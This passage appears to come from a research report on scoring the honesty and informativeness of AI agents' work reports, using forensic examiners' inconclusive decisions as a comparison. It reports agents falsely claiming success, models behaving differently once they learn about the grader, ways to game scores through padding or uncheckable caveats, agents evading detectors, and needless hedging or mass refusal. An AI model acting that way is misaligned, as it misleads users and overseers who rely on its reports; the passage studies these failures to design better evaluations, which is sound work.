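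Examiners also hedge more when the material is harder. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* compared results for two makes of pistol. When both cartridge cases came from the same gun, examiners answered "inconclusive" 11.7 percentage points more often for Berettas than for HiPoints, while outright error rates hardly differed. Readers should want this kind of caution, because the examiners apparently withheld more answers where they would otherwise have made more mistakes.

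Examiners' habits also affect how often they answer "inconclusive". Of the 218 examiners in the 2014 study, 96 never gave that answer when the cartridge cases came from different guns, while 45 gave it for all ten of their different-gun sets. Those 45 produced 450 of the 735 inconclusives. The quality of the marks can't explain this split, because the researchers made everyone's sets with the same 25 pistols. Some examiners thought an elimination was impossible when every cartridge case came from the same model of gun, and others answered "elimination" whenever they couldn't make an identification.

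The 45 could tell the guns apart about as well as their colleagues, even though they look like extreme hedgers. They also compared 225 same-gun sets. All 218 examiners together gave only 11 inconclusives on such sets, so the 45 must have given a definite answer on at least 95% of theirs. In their reports "inconclusive" meant roughly "I found no match", which is useful to readers who know the convention but misleads others.

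### Can "inconclusive" be a wrong answer?

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be correct or incorrect. They also count an identification as an error if the evidence was inconclusive. Such an identification can be true without the evidence to support it, like the login agent's claim about password-reset emails. By the same reasoning, an examiner who calls clear marks inconclusive has misdescribed the evidence.

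Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the point more bluntly in *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), an account of the dispute in the science magazine Undark. She says a student who answered "inconclusive" in an exam would not get the mark, because the answer shows that the student doesn't know.

Monson and colleagues reject this view. Drawing on work by Biedermann and others, they argue that an examiner who reports an inconclusive makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the report cannot be false. Bullets and cartridge cases often carry too few marks for a definite answer, and an examiner who says so is declining to guess. They add that inconclusives help prevent false identifications, and that combining the two in one error rate would hide the figure courts most need. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box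 Studies* (2025) reports that Arkes and Koehler also think error rates can acceptably exclude inconclusives.

An examiner who reports an inconclusive is making a claim about the marks, and that claim can be wrong, though the critics are right that it is not a claim about the gun. It is hard to tell when the claim is wrong, because the only available standard is other examiners' judgement. Monson and colleagues describe a study in which 13 examiners judged 20 sets of specimens and agreed unanimously on only seven. In a study of palm prints, 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

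Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, avoid the word "error" and separate whether the examiner followed the procedure (method conformance) from how well the procedure tells matching items from non-matching ones (method performance). This distinction helps with cases that a single error rate describes poorly. In the FBI study, for example, 7% of examiners worked under a laboratory policy against eliminating a gun on the basis of its fine marks. Such an examiner can follow the rules perfectly and still never eliminate a gun of the same type as the one used in the crime.

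The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) adopted the same distinction. It concluded that existing error rates were unsuitable for describing how well the method performs, and proposed giving courts a table with two rows for the truth and three columns for the examiner's conclusion. That seems better than any of the four scoring rules, because readers can see how often each answer occurs and weigh the harms themselves.

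### Do examiners hedge more when they know it is a test?

Examiners in these studies knew someone would check their answers. Critics suspect this made them more cautious than usual, because they "can avoid risking an error on a test item by calling inconclusive," according to a 2025 paper quoted by Undark. If so, the studies understate how often examiners make mistakes in real cases.

Comparing averages gives only weak support to the suspicion. According to Undark, examiners surveyed in 2022 estimated that about 20% of their casework results were inconclusive, while earlier studies had found rates above 50%. But the survey respondents were volunteers, and *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* warns that they may not recall such details accurately. The rate also depends on the material. In the 2014 study, examiners knew they were taking part in research, yet they answered "inconclusive"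 23% of the time overall, close to the casework estimate. In the FBI study, which used ammunition chosen to be difficult, the rate was 46%.

Researchers don't agree on whether casework is easier than the tests. Monson and colleagues assume that it generally is, but *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) points out that no earlier study had measured accuracy on damaged bullets, which are common at crime scenes.

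The Houston Forensic Science Center has a better way to study the question. Since December 2015 it has slipped mock cases into its examiners' ordinary workload. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 such cases, which included 529 comparisons with a known right answer of identification or elimination. The examiners made no false identifications and no false eliminations, but answered "inconclusive" in 225 comparisons, or 43%. (The published figure of 40.3% has a larger denominator, which includes items unfit for comparison.)

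| Items | Guns | Comparisons | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | Same | 194 | 5% |
| Cartridge cases | Different | 71 | 66% |
| Bullets | Same | 192 | 57% |
| Bullets | Different | 72 | 82% |

The absence of errors is only limited evidence of accuracy. There were only 143 comparisons between different guns, and examiners with a 1% rate of false identification would make no mistakes in that many about a quarter of the time. A second examiner also had to agree with each conclusion, which the two larger studies did not allow.

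Examiners who were mostly unaware of the test judged 74% of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive, a higher share than in the FBI study, where every examiner knew. Knowing about a test is therefore not the only reason examiners answer "inconclusive" so often. But the laboratory deliberately included some difficult items, so the comparison can't show that examiners hedge less when they know about a test.

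Examiners sometimes recognised a mock case, as when one noticed that a gun smelled too old for it. Those who spotted a test earned a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test owed the laboratory's director a dollar. Undark reports that Scurich, Albright and colleagues used the recognised tests in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) and found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had realised that the case was a test.

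This is the most direct evidence that examiners hedge more under scrutiny, but it is fragile. Only three of the 11 examiners detected the bullet tests, and only three detected the cartridge-case tests. Individual habits vary so much that a few people's preferences could produce a large difference. The tests they detected may also have contained unusual items. Other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal's editor told Undark that it had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper. Peter Stout, who heads the Houston laboratory and co-wrote the paper, thinks examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested, but cautions that the results may not apply to the roughly 900 examiners across the country.

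### Is punishment the cause?

None of these studies changed the penalty for a mistake and then measured what examiners did. Telling examiners that they are being tested is a poor substitute for changing the penalty, because it affects their incentives in two opposite ways. It gives them more reason to be careful, since any mistake will be found, which isn't certain in a real case. But nobody goes to prison over a test, and Monson and colleagues suggest that examiners might take less care for that reason.

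Fear of false accusations alone also doesn't explain the pattern of inconclusives well. That fear would make examiners hesitate to say "identification", so it should produce inconclusives mainly where the marks look alike. But in a quarter of the FBI study's conclusions about bullets from different guns, examiners saw disagreement between the marks and still answered "inconclusive" rather than "elimination".

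Other explanations fit better. AFTE's scale requires "significant disagreement" for an elimination, and some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks. Several participants in the FBI study said they found it hard to exclude a gun they didn't have in hand to test. Examiners may also avoid eliminations because they fear clearing a gun that was used in a crime. Whatever the cause, the harm from a missing elimination falls mainly on a suspect, so the examiner has little reason to reduce it.

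Making every examiner more cautious is also a poorly targeted remedy, because a few people make a large share of the mistakes. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications in the 2014 study, and 13 of the 173 in the FBI study made 54 of its 112 errors. If everyone became more hesitant, the accurate majority would miss many right answers. Retraining the few or supervising them more closely would sacrifice fewer right answers, if a laboratory could identify them.

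### What carries over to AI agents

Evaluators can use the same full table of answers for agents' reports. It would compare the agent's label for each claim ("verified", "failed" or "not tested") with whether the transcript establishes the claim, contradicts it or contains no test of it. This would show both overclaiming and needless hedging, whereas a single error rate can hide either. Evaluators would still have to choose weights if they wanted a combined score.

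This is easier to check for agents than for examiners, because an agent's transcript often settles questions that an examiner's colleagues can only argue about. But when the agent ran a related test, as with the OpenCode plugin, someone still has to judge how far the result extends.

A fixed vocabulary would help only if everyone used it the same way. Examiners had an official scale with written definitions, and 96 of them still used "elimination" where 45 others used "inconclusive". Two agents could easily disagree like this about "unverified". Stating the reason for the label would help, as the three levels of inconclusive did. The user would need to take different next steps after reading "I ran no test", "the test gave mixed results" or "the test failed, possibly because of the test itself".

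Houston's mock cases are also worth copying: a developer could mix tasks with known faults into an agent's normal work and compare its reports with those from an announced test. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behaviour according to what they had learned about the grader, so an agent's honesty in an obvious test may be weak evidence of honesty in its ordinary reports.

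Liability and reputation carry over poorly to agents. An examiner must defend conclusions in court under their own name and has a career to lose. An agent has no career, and a penalty affects its later reports only if developers use it in training or describe it in the agent's instructions. Training can also apply far heavier and more uniform pressure than any professional body, over thousands of graded attempts. So the examiners' record doesn't rule out a collapse into withholding everything, like the one Che and colleagues produced. Individual differences also matter less for agents, since every copy of a model shares the same tendencies. Retraining a model therefore changes all its reports, whereas five careless examiners can be retrained without affecting the other 213.

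The professions also differ in when the truth comes out. In a criminal case it may never come out, so examiners' accuracy has to be studied with artificial samples. Company auditors must warn investors when they have substantial doubt that a business will survive roughly the next year, and they learn the outcome fairly soon. But their warnings can affect it, for example by prompting managers to raise money or lenders to withdraw, so a company's survival after a warning does not prove that the warning was needless.

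Agents' caveats can have the same effect. If a report says nobody has tested the phone app, and the user then tests and fixes it before release, the app will work. Someone who checks only the outcome will think the caveat was unnecessary, but the transcript would still show that the agent was right to include it.

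## How can a score penalise both failures at once?

A score penalises both failures if it deducts marks for assurances that the transcript does not support and for established results that the report withholds. Several common measures deduct marks for only one of these. The login repair is a good test case because all three reports describe the same work, in which six claims passed their tests, three went untested and one (the lock) failed. Report A calls all ten claims verified, report B labels each one correctly, and report C calls all ten unverified.

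### Precision, recall and F1

Precision alone can't fault report C, whose precision is undefined because it verifies nothing. Recall alone can't fault report A, which gets full marks despite a precision of 0.6. The usual remedy is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A harmonic mean stays near the smaller of its two numbers. A report that labelled just one of the six established claims "verified", and no other claims, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.17. Their ordinary average is 0.58, but the F1 is only 0.29. Report A gets 0.75 and report B gets 1. Report C's precision is undefined, so we use an equivalent formula that divides twice the number of correct "verified" labels by that same figure plus the number of wrong and missing ones. Report C gets 0.

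F1 still gives report A too high a score, especially when most claims are sound. About four in five of the claims that Yang and colleagues labelled were faithful. If the transcript established four-fifths of a report's claims, an agent that called everything verified without looking would get an F1 of 0.89. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's F1 with the F1 it would get by calling every claim in the same work verified.

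Like precision and recall, F1 would stay perfect if report B listed the broken lock under "not tested". An evaluator can fix this by using macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for the three labels ("verified", "not tested" and "failed"). Report B still gets 1, but would drop to 0.62 if it mislabelled the lock this way. Report A falls to 0.25 because it never uses two of the labels. Report C gets 0.15, all of it from the three claims that were untested.

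### The reliability score

Gao and colleagues used a different formula to judge KARL, their method for training models to abstain. It comes from earlier work by Xu and others:

reliability = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T,

where T is the share of questions the model gets right, F the share it gets wrong and U the share it declines. When the model answers most questions, the score depends mainly on avoiding errors. When it declines most of them, the score depends mainly on how many right answers are left. To apply the formula to a work report, one can treat "verified" and "failed" as answers and "not tested" as an abstention. Report A then scores 0.60, report B 0.91 and report C 0.

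A model can lower its error rate by declining to answer, so the rate needs to be read alongside a score that penalises refusals. R-Tuning, one of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared with KARL, relabels the training questions a model is unsure of as "I don't know" and then trains the model on them. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, Llama got only 1.9% of questions wrong after R-Tuning, the lowest error rate of the seven methods. It also had the worst reliability score, 21 out of 100 compared with 82 for the untrained model, because it declined 87.8% of the questions. The untrained model had answered 81.7% of the questions correctly.

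After R-Tuning, 84% of the answers Llama still gave were right, barely more than the 82% before training, so whether an answer was right made little difference to whether Llama withheld it.

The reliability score has a serious flaw of its own. Since T, F and U add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

reliability = 1 − F − U².

The penalty for withholding therefore starts near zero and grows with each question declined. A model that needlessly declines one question in a hundred loses only 0.0001. Once it declines more than half, even a justified "I don't know" lowers the score more than a wrong answer would. After training with the three-valued reward, Qwen got 11.9% of NaturalQuestions right and 5.1% wrong and declined 83.0%, for a score of 0.26. If it had deliberately given wrong answers to 33 of every 83 questions it declined, its score would have risen to 0.37. The formula is a reasonable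 summary for models that answer most questions, but it would be a dangerous training reward. It also suits work reports poorly when much of the work is untested.

### Error rate against answer rate

An evaluator can avoid such formulas by reporting two numbers, the answer rate and the share of those answers that are wrong. The table gives both for four versions of Llama on ARC-Challenge, using the results from Gao and colleagues.

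| Training | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 18.1% |
| KARL | 90.9% | 12.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 81.9% | 12.2% |
| R-Tuning | 12.2% | 15.6% |

The version trained with KARL answers more questions than the other two trained versions, and a slightly smaller share of its answers are wrong.

If an agent attaches a probability to each claim, an evaluator can use a single report to plot how the share of false claims changes with confidence. The evaluator starts with the most confident claims, calculates the share that are false, then lowers the cut-off and repeats. Suppose report B gave 95% to the six passed items, 60% to the three untested ones and 5% to the lock. The false share would be 0% for the top six claims, 11% for the top nine (one false) and 20% for all ten (two false). If an agent instead gave 80% to every claim, the claims could not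 be ranked. Any selection from them would be 20% false on average, so the curve would be flat. A flat curve is therefore a sign of blanket hedging, whatever level of confidence the agent chose.

### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, shows how much a single published rate can hide. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The test covers what models remember rather than what they did, but it involves the same choice between asserting something and holding back.

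Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the penalty rule with a penalty of 1.

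The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63% in September. It was therefore wrong on about 19% of all questions, and in fewer than a quarter of its answers. A model can make fewer mistakes than another and still have a higher rate. For example, a model that gets 90% of questions right, gets 6% wrong and declines 4% has a rate of 60%, while one that gets 10% right, gets 9% wrong and declines 81% has a rate of 10%.

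A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. On an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A rate that low could come from a model that knew nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The next table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the scores in the last column are calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate.

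| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Net score (penalty 1) | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | 29 |

Which model scores best depends on the penalty for each error. Opus 5.5 scores best if the penalty is less than about 0.6 points, Carbon if it is between there and about 4, and Argon if it is higher. With a penalty of 9, Opus 5.5 scores far worse than a model that answers no questions, which would score 0. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it gets 17 fewer questions right per hundred than Opus 5.5.

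A high accuracy can mislead too. On the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68%, higher than any of these models, but its net score was only 46 because it got about 22% of the questions wrong. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but that ranking doesn't show how often the model guesses wrongly.

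The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Argon's rate was 15% on the older set and 4% on the newer one, so rates from different versions of the test are not comparable.

Publishing both figures still leaves the question of how to combine them. Artificial Analysis' overall index weights accuracy at 10% and the share of non-hallucinations at 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With those weights, Argon earns about 9.6 of the 15 available points and Opus 5.5 about 9.0, although Opus 5.5 has the higher net score. A model that declined every question would still get 5 points.

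The equivalent rate for a work report is the share of unestablished claims that the agent calls verified. It is 100% for report A and 0% for both B and C, so the evaluator would also need recall to tell a good report from a useless one.

### Scoring stated probabilities

The Brier rule scores probabilities instead of labels. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average, across all claims, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

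Eight of the ten login claims turn out to be true. An agent that is certain of all ten gets a penalty of 0 on each of those eight and 1 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.20. An agent that says 80% every time gets 0.04 on each true claim and 0.64 on each false one, for an average of 0.16. Report B, with the probabilities given above, averages about 0.07.

The rule is hard to exploit by misstating one's confidence. If an agent believes a claim has probability q of being true and states c instead, its expected cost is

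q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when c equals q. So the agent does best by stating what it believes.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the average cost splits into three parts:

Brier cost = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

To calculate the calibration error, the claims are grouped by stated probability. The error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that proved true, averaged over all the claims. Resolution, introduced at the start of this report, is higher when the groups differ more in how often their claims prove true. Base uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It depends on the work, so the agent can't change it by rewording its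 report.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every claim | 0.040 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 80% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.090 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 95%, 60% and 5% (report B) | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

An evaluator who looked only at calibration would rank the flat 80% forecast above report B, which has a small calibration error but shows the reader where to look. The full Brier score correctly ranks report B above the flat forecast, because it subtracts resolution and the flat forecast has none.

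If nearly every claim is true, however, the base uncertainty is tiny, so even a flat forecast gets a low penalty. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the penalty by the base uncertainty and subtracting the result from 1. Report B then scores 0.56, the flat 80% forecast scores 0, and a report that is certain of every claim scores −0.25.

Probabilities also let different readers use the same report. Che and colleagues recommend that the model always state its confidence and that whoever deploys it apply the threshold λ/(1 + λ) afterwards. With a penalty of 1, a reader of report B would rely on every claim above 50%, which is everything except the lock. With a penalty of 9, the reader would rely on only the six items that passed.

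The Brier score can be read as an average over such readers, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a reader with threshold t, the penalty is t for relying on a false claim and 1 − t for ignoring a true one, which is the penalty rule on a different scale. When the agent gives a true claim probability c, every reader with a threshold above c ignores it, and the average penalty is (1 − c)²/2. When the claim is false, every reader with a threshold below c relies on it, and the average penalty is c²/2. Either way, the average is half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives casual readers as much weight as demanding ones, which may be wrong for a login system that is about to go live.

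Like any score based on truth alone, the Brier rule rewards lucky guesses. An agent could falsely claim to have tested the password-reset emails, state 99% confidence that they work, and receive almost no penalty if they do. The rule also requires someone to know the truth about every claim, which is practical in a benchmark with hidden tests but seldom in daily use. A sensible evaluation would check the agent's labels against the transcript and, where the outcomes are known, check its probabilities against them.

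### The three-report test

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test a scoring method before anyone relies on it. The evaluator writes three reports on the same work records, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. The method should give all three the same credit for the task and different marks for reporting.

In one of their cases, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form and the server code behind it, the build passed, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. The agent's report can serve as the overstated version. A faithful version would say that the form and server code are updated and the build passes, but that the separate controls still use text boxes. An over-hedged version would say that the agent can't confirm that any of the changes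 work.

The task credit should be the same because the code is the same. If the credit rises with the overstated report, the grader is responding to the prose. Advani's judges would probably fail this test, since they tended to rate false claims of success as more complete than admissions of failure. Separate scores also keep good code from offsetting a misleading report, or a candid report from offsetting poor code. Yang and colleagues have not run the test, so it remains a proposal.

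The login reports can serve as a test set for it. The table adds a report D, which lists the six passed tests and omits the other four claims. For macro-F1 and reliability, those four claims count as unlabelled and withheld. In the Brier row, "verified" counts as 100%, B keeps its stated probabilities, every claim in C counts as 50%, and each report is scored only on the claims it mentions.

| Measure | A: all verified | B: accurate | C: all unverified | D: passed tests only |
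|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Macro-F1 over three labels | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Brier cost (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |

F1, macro-F1, reliability and the Brier rule all rank report B above A and C, so all four pass the test as Yang and colleagues describe it. Report D, which omits claims, is harder to catch. F1 gives D the same score as B, and the Brier rule ranks D above B because it doesn't penalise omitted claims. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, so it would make sense to add a report like D to the test.

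### Ways to cheat

Padding is the easiest way to raise a score that counts claims. Suppose the login agent keeps report A and adds 30 true but trivial claims, such as that it opened the settings file. Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.95, while the Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The reader still relies on the same four unsupported assurances and has more to read. Splitting one result into several sentences has the same effect. Yang and colleagues faced a related problem when they counted false claims, and merged repeated statements of the same point.

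The best defence is a fixed list of claims that someone other than the agent draws up from the user's request, with one line for each thing the user needs to know. A missing line counts against the report. The agent can add other claims, but they earn no points if true and lose points if false. Under these rules, the padded report A scores no better than the original, and report D no longer looks perfect. The list also stops an agent from replacing a requirement with a narrower, true claim.

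A fixed list takes effort to write and can't anticipate everything. An agent that finds a security hole nobody asked about should get credit for reporting it, so evaluators would need a way to reward unexpected findings that a reader would act on. A list that developers can see may also end up in training. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping some of its questions private. Across 86 models, the average gap between private and public net scores was only 0.2 points, which suggests that models had not simply memorised the public questions.

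An agent can also cheat with a caveat that nobody can check. "Some edge cases may need further testing" is true of almost any software, so no transcript could contradict it. A judge that looks for any admission of a gap might accept it, and a detector that examines only checkable claims would skip it. The agent could then point to the caveat whatever went wrong. One simple rule is to give no credit for a caveat that could appear unchanged in a report on different work. With a fixed list, a caveat counts only if it names an item on the list and gives its status.

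The score should also reflect what happens if the reader believes the report. Yang and colleagues contrast two errors. In one, an agent gave a wrong count, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. In the other, an agent said a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project). The pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so anyone relying on the report would have wrongly believed the merged code included it. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that decide what gets accepted, merged, deployed or built upon.

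An evaluator could put this into a table of costs. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Transcript | Report says "verified" | Report says "not tested" | Report says "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No test | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Test failed | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Report A gets a penalty of 19 points, report B gets none, and report C gets 11. If report B listed the lock as untested, its penalty would be 5. Report A does worse than report C because each needless retest adds only 1 point. If each added 3, report C's penalty would be 23 and it would come last. The right weight depends on how many needless retests a team would accept to avoid one missed fault, so no formula can settle it. Penalties could also vary by claim, with a larger one for a broken lock than for a misplaced menu link. Report B has no penalty under any weights, so evaluators who disagree about the weights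 can still agree that it is the best report.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these scores assume that the grader reads the transcript correctly. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gives an idea of how often a good grader does. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim the researchers had found. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

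| On 2,356 labelled claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims it wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report that the baseline passed, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead, and FaithDetector flagged the mismatch.

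These figures may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Yang and colleagues left out claims that their annotators couldn't resolve, which are likely to be the hard ones, and they acknowledge that the annotations may contain some of the same errors that the detector makes. The agents in their sample also had no reason to evade the detector.

On average, FaithDetector is accurate enough to encourage honest claims. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each claim the detector passes and loses 9 for each it flags. A faithful claim is then worth about 0.78 points and an unfaithful one about −7.7, so the agent should assert what it has established and nothing else.

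But the detector may do much worse than its average on some kinds of claim. One example is its false alarm about package-lock.json, a file that the command "npm install" had almost certainly created. The command normally writes this file to record the exact versions of a project's components. Even the baseline accepted that claim.

An agent trained on that verdict could learn to list the directory after every installation, which would do little harm. It could also learn to write that the file "may have been created", and to hedge every other routine consequence of a command that worked. Asserting a sound claim stops being worthwhile when the detector flags more than 1/(1 + λ) of claims like it, which is one in ten when the penalty λ is 9. If FaithDetector flagged more than a tenth of these routine inferences, training on its verdicts would encourage needless hedging on them, even with an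 overall false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

Missed overclaims create the opposite incentive. An agent gains on average from a given kind of overclaim when the detector misses more than λ/(1 + λ) of them, which is half with a penalty of 1 and nine-tenths with a penalty of 9. A heavier penalty therefore makes it harder to gain from missed overclaims, but it also makes false alarms more likely to suppress sound claims. Only a more accurate detector reduces both problems. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it, and they recommend using the detector as an aid to human reviewers.

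Marking a whole report as pass or fail would magnify the effect of false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, a report with ten faithful claims has a 20% chance of at least one, compared with 2.2% for a report with a single claim. Agents would have a reason to write less even if everything they wrote was true. Scoring each line of a fixed list separately avoids most of this problem, because a false alarm then affects only that line's score. For routine inferences like the one about the package-lock file, the grader also needs an explicit rule on which effects of a successful command count as established.

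## What makes agents' reports more accurate without making them less informative?

Agents report their work more accurately when they have to give evidence for their claims and when their tools list their own limits. The evidence that these reports stay informative is weaker, because most tests of these methods counted only false claims. The best evidence on both overclaiming and blanket hedging comes from other kinds of long text, such as factual answers and business reports.

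### A required evidence format

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what models tell a user after a tool has failed. They wrote 100 tasks, each with a user's request and the record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. The model had to reply to the user without retrying the tool.

Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, producing 3,600 replies for people to score. The baseline instructions asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second set also banned unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step. The third, which Zhu and colleagues call an evidence contract, required labelled fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

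| Replies | Baseline | General instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Were useful | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The general instruction worked much better on some models than on others. It cut false reports of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the evidence contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%. The contract changed the wording, rules and layout together, so we can't tell which of these changes helped. The scorers could also recognise its layout, and Zhu and colleagues don't report having a second person check the scores.

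A larger problem is that a tool failed in every task. An agent that always replied "I couldn't do this, but here is what you can try" would never falsely report success, and it would probably score well on usefulness too, because a reply counts as useful if it offers whatever help is still possible after the failure. The 98.8% therefore doesn't show that reports stay informative when the work succeeds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for matching tasks in which the tool works.

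The contract itself might encourage needless caveats, because it has a field for limitations and an agent may fill it even when no limitation matters. In the login example, the agent might report that logging out works and then add that it tried only one browser, even if no one cares about other browsers. Those matching tasks would show how often that happens.

The baseline errors were also concentrated in tasks where the user put pressure on the model. The first three models tested falsely reported success 85% of the time on the 20 tasks that pushed them to choose an answer. Those tasks account for 17 percentage points of the models' overall 28.5% rate of false reports. The rate was also high on tasks that asked the model to conceal the failure, but near zero on neutral tasks and on those where the user was merely in a hurry.

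Ordinary coding reports tend to go wrong in a different way. In the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected, the agent had often passed some tests and then concluded more than those tests showed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* has no tasks with partial success, so it offers little evidence on whether a required format would have stopped the agent with the OpenCode plugin from promising that startup would not hang.

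### Clearer tool output and a second check

An agent can't report a limit that is missing from its tools' output. Jeffries, whose archive assistant found 20 documents when there were 4,772, also measured how agents' answers changed when the tool output included the missing facts. Three models answered each of 32 test questions five times with each version of the output. The improved version sometimes also included instructions for handling the new facts, so the effect can't be attributed to the added facts alone.

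| Fact missing from the original output | Overclaims, original output | Overclaims, improved output |
|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of a long document | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| An ID number belonged to a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The improved output labelled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, and the same line gave a second page number that the tool had derived from the same guess. Agents sometimes passed on the caution for the first number but presented the second as certain.

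The improved output made little difference in the last row, where the user asked for a scan ID but the output contained only a document ID. Only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that the output contained no scan ID. As in the forced-choice tasks, the request implied that an answer existed.

Jeffries's graders accepted any answer with a qualification that covered the doubtful figure. An agent that hedged every figure would have scored 0% throughout, so these results show a large drop in overclaiming but can't rule out an increase in needless caveats.

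A second check can also catch a false claim before the user sees it. *Coati* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate phone apps, in which an audit can reject an agent's claim to have finished a task. Without the audit, 9 of 112 such claims were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of the 299 claims that passed the audit (5.4%). There were so few false claims that chance could explain this difference. The rate of successful tasks was about the same with and without the audit.

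The audit probably also rejected some correct claims. It rejected 61 claims over three trials, about 20 per trial, and let through about five false ones per trial. If every rejection was right, the agent made about 25 false claims per trial with the audit, compared with nine without it. Either the agent declared success more readily with the audit, or the audit rejected finished work. In 40 of the 61 cases the agent later completed the task, so a mistaken rejection would have delayed the work without adding a caveat to the report. In the other 21, the agent eventually reported failure, which *Coati* describes as honest.

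A checker also needs the right evidence. In one task, an agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in an app. It hid one of six and claimed to have finished. An earlier version of the audit checked the final screen and accepted the claim because the other five listings were further down the page. Once the audit also received a record of whether the agent had reached the end of the list, the agent succeeded in every run.

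Sometimes the check fails. In an earlier trial, two of 116 audits timed out and the system reported those tasks as done. It now labels such tasks unverified, a caveat with a specific cause that a user can act on.

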